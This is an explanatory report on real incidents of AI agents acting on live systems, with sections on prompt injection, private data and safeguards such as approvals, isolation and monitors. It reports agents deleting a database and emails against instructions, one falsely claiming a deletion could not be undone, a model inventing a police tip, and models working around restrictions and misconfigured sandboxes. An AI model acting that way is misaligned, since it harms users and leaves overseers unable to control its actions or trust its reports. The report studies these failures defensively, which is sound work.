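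The benefit of review is harder to quantify. Anthropic's records of Claude Code suggest that experts in a task rescue troubled sessions more often than novices do, which fits the idea that reviewers need to know what a correct result looks like. The near-misses in Surge's study suggest that reviewers should compare the work with the original request item by item, because someone who only tried the new feature might never have noticed that two functions were in the wrong place.

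Reviewers also depend on what the agent tells them. The business owner can read all 25 reminders and find nothing wrong. If the agent couldn't open ten other invoices in the accounting service and didn't mention it, the owner couldn't tell from the drafts that ten customers were missing.

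## Case reports: agents acting on real accounts and systems

If an agent leaves ten customers out of a batch of payment reminders, the business owner can send the missing ones next week. Other mistakes are harder to fix. A deleted file may survive in a backup, but a sent email stays with the recipient, and a stranger who has read a bank statement still knows what it said. Whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, what copies exist, and who controls them.

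### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building a web app with the coding agent from Replit, a platform for writing and running software. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an article reposted on a Spanish university's blog, Replit hosted both the app and the database, and the agent could change the live data as well as the code.

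Lemkin told the agent to make no further changes to the code. On the ninth day of the project, he found that it had deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the lost records covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The agent had broken rules before. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces a post in which Lemkin complains of it "constantly ignoring code freezes", and Tom's Hardware lists overwritten code and made-up data among the earlier problems. Lemkin kept using the agent and was still impressed by its writing and its response to ideas. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had also been told to show all proposed changes before making them. It could break both rules because nothing in the software enforced them.

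When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence about the cause, since a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without any record of why it acted. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the deletion couldn't be undone. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Replit did recover the data, but Lemkin had apparently believed the agent and was relying on it to tell him whether recovery was possible.

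### An inbox and a lost instruction

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had done well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. In February 2026, Yue asked it to look at a real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

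The first failure seems to have been in the harness. Dataconomy reports that the size of the inbox triggered a technical process that removed Yue's instruction. This process was probably the automatic shortening of a long conversation history, which Anthropic warns can lose early instructions in Claude Code. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenClaw was already archiving old email from other accounts when Yue added this inbox. If the shortened history kept the archiving job but lost Yue's instruction, clearing out the new inbox would have looked like the next part of that job.

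Weeks of success on the test inbox couldn't reveal this problem if the inbox was too small to trigger it. A copy of the real inbox would have been a much better test. The agent also had permission to delete messages, although the request only required reading them. With read-only access, losing the instruction would have done no harm. Many email services keep deleted messages for a few weeks, so Yue may have been able to recover hers later, but not while the agent was still running.

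### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude acted on real websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, then filled in and submitted the form as a possible witness. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which mentions a person "matching the description", although the site had given no description.

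Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. This gap better explains why the model pressed the button than why it invented a sighting. A false statement in a murder case is arguably destructive, so a more careful model might have stopped under the same instructions.

Anthropic told the police about Claude's false tip on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The harm was small because the recipient's filter caught the tip. Nothing on Anthropic's side had caught it in time, and once Claude had sent it, only the police could remove it.

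In a separate case, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website that Anthropic doesn't name, when it should have stopped just before submitting. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, identifies the forms as 20 incomplete visa applications and says the agents submitted them after practice environments failed to load. The Associated Press story in Fortune confirms only that forms went to a government site, so Cross's details are uncertain.

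### A simulation connected to the internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the most serious of these cases, four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a human configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests. As is usual in such tests, the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions.

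Anthropic found three of the incidents when it first searched its records, but it missed a set of transcripts. In August it found the fourth, which had happened in January. It notified everyone affected.

### Habits from testing and other explanations

Coding agents practise in sandboxes, where persistence usually works and rerunning a failed command takes only a few seconds. But if a personal agent sends a flatmate $900 for rent and the payment app times out, the payment may still have gone through, and a second attempt could send another $900. The agent should check the account's recent payments before trying again.

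Working around an obstacle can also have quite different effects on a real website than in a sandbox, where the obstacle is usually a bug or a missing package and getting around it is part of the job. On a real website, a login page or a fee is often there because somebody decided to restrict access. An agent that keeps going until it has finished may also submit a form that it should have left for a person to check, whereas submitting a form in a practice environment only ends the exercise.

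The incidents fit this explanation to different degrees, and each has at least one other plausible cause:

| Incident | Permissions | Instructions | Habits from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent could change live data | Clear, but not enforced | Possible |
| OpenClaw | The agent could delete mail when it only needed to read | Clear, but apparently lost | Little sign |
| False tip | The model could submit forms on live sites | Did not rule out forms | Plausible |
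| Security tests | A mistake gave the models internet access | Wrongly described the test as a simulation | Likely |

Anthropic's reading of its October cases is the best evidence for the role of habits. It classifies most of them as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Besides the submitted forms, these cases include getting around technical limits on outside servers, on restricted data and in Claude's own tool for reading web pages. Matter's agents, which faked packages they couldn't install, behaved similarly.

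None of this shows that training on code produced the habit of working around restrictions. An agent rewarded for finishing office tasks might learn it too. The security tests are also an awkward example, because Claude's job was to attack the target and it had been told that the target wasn't real. It matters whether Claude had enough evidence to notice that this was wrong.

Whatever caused the Replit and OpenClaw errors, they did so much damage because of the agents' permissions. But a more cautious model might have prevented both. Even without Yue's instruction, an agent could ask before deleting 200 emails from an inbox it had just started to work on. Since a change to either the model or the setup could have been enough, it seems wrong to blame only one.

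### How common such incidents are

The public cases don't show how often agents fail. Lemkin and Yue wrote about their agents because something had gone badly wrong, and few people post about an agent that archives email correctly, so agents look worse than they are. But users also don't report mistakes they never notice, such as a misfiled payment. The stories that spread are mostly about sudden, visible damage, which may not be the most common kind.

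Anthropic's September report is unusual in giving the number of transcripts the company searched. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access during a security test and found three incidents, or about one per 47,000. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

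The rate of four serious cases in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, means very little because many of those transcripts gave Claude no chance to reach an outside system. The rate also depends on what counts as serious, and Anthropic considers the cases in its October report much less severe. Scans can also miss cases, as the first search showed. To estimate the risk of a personal agent, a company would have to count how often agents had the chance to send or delete something or make a payment, and how often they did so wrongly. People would also have to check a sample of the runs that nobody had complained about.

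### Instructions hidden in messages and web pages

A personal agent reads text from people other than its user, some of whom may be hostile. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions for the agent in a web page, document or email. BitDegree, a cryptocurrency site, reported OpenAI's warning in July 2025 that such an attack could lead its agent to share private information or take other actions the user never intended.

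The attack works because the text of any email the agent opens goes into the same prompt as the user's request. The harness can label this text as external, but the model still has to treat it as information and not as a command. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's messages, and one of them contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest bank statement. The user sees an ordinary message. If the model follows the instruction, every tool works correctly and no error appears.

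Better error recovery would not help here, because an agent that is good at finding files and repairing failed commands may also be better at carrying out a hostile instruction.

*Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (The AI Wire, 2026) summarises Willison's account of the danger, which comes from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An email account provides all three by itself, because it holds private messages, anyone can write to it, and it can send mail. Coding agents can also be attacked through the web pages or other people's code they read, but one working in a sandbox on a public project, with no passwords, can leak much less.

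Willison found that ChatGPT Work has unrestricted internet access and its own browser. The documentation had so little detail that he asked the agent to list its tools, and it named 223. According to The AI Wire, OpenAI had not explained how the product defends against prompt injection. Without that explanation, it is hard for a user to judge whether to connect an inbox. The product may still have defences, and OpenAI had described some for the earlier ChatGPT Agent.

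### Private information

An agent can also disclose private information when no attacker is involved. If a landlord asks for proof that the rent was paid, an agent might attach the whole bank statement, which also shows the user's salary and a payment to a clinic. The request is legitimate and the statement proves the payment, so a programmer's test would not catch the mistake of including the other information. Deleting the sent message afterwards would not remove the landlord's copy.

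OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT Agent advises users to turn on only the apps needed for the current task and to avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." It also advises them to take over the browser to enter passwords instead of typing them into the conversation, and to clear the browser's data after sensitive sessions.

This advice is sensible for an agent that does one job and stops, but it is much harder to follow with a personal agent, because part of the appeal is that the agent already has access when something comes up. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Reynar (2026) quotes OpenAI's claims that Dots can connect to "over 4,000 apps" and work towards a user's goals "24/7". An agent that looks for useful things to do can't know in advance which apps it will need. Each extra connection gives it more chances to help, but also adds to the private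 material it could disclose.

### Approval, access, isolation and logs

The most obvious safeguard is to require approval before an irreversible action, but the requirement has to be enforced. Yue's condition was a sentence in the prompt, and it apparently disappeared from there. OpenAI lets users of workspace agents require permission before an agent edits a spreadsheet, sends an email or adds a calendar event. If the harness holds the action until the user agrees, the safeguard doesn't depend on the rule staying in the prompt.

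Narrower access can make some approvals unnecessary. When a Dot looks for ways to help in the background, it uses read-only tools. In an OpenAI example that Reynar repeats, a Dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after the tester approved. Read-only tools prevent an agent from deleting an inbox, but they don't fully prevent disclosure, because a request to open a web page can carry information to whoever runs the site. As part of its response to the deleted database, Replit separated development and live databases so that an agent can work on an app's code without touching its customers' data.

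Running an agent on a separate computer doesn't protect the accounts it can access. OpenClaw ran on a Mac mini but still had access to Yue's email. A Dot's cloud computer likewise keeps it away from the files on a user's laptop, but not from the services the user has connected. Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports finding several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, although none led to a compromise of outside systems. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases.

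Logs let people reconstruct what an agent did, but the false tip shows how long a record can go unread. Anthropic has since added an automatic monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. A monitor like this would be harder to build for personal accounts, where the same action, such as deleting 200 old emails, can be right or wrong depending on what the user wanted.

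Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. This may involve a trade-off, since an agent that gives up at the first obstacle isn't much use. The aim would be an agent that keeps working when a package is missing but stops when an account is locked, which requires it to distinguish a technical fault from a restriction someone chose to impose.

Approval avoids some of this difficulty by leaving the judgment to someone who knows the facts. If an agent has misread the rent as a gift and is about to stop the payments, the user has a good chance of catching the mistake when the approval request reads "Cancel the monthly $900 gift to Sam?", but probably not when it reads "Apply 14 changes to your recurring payments?"
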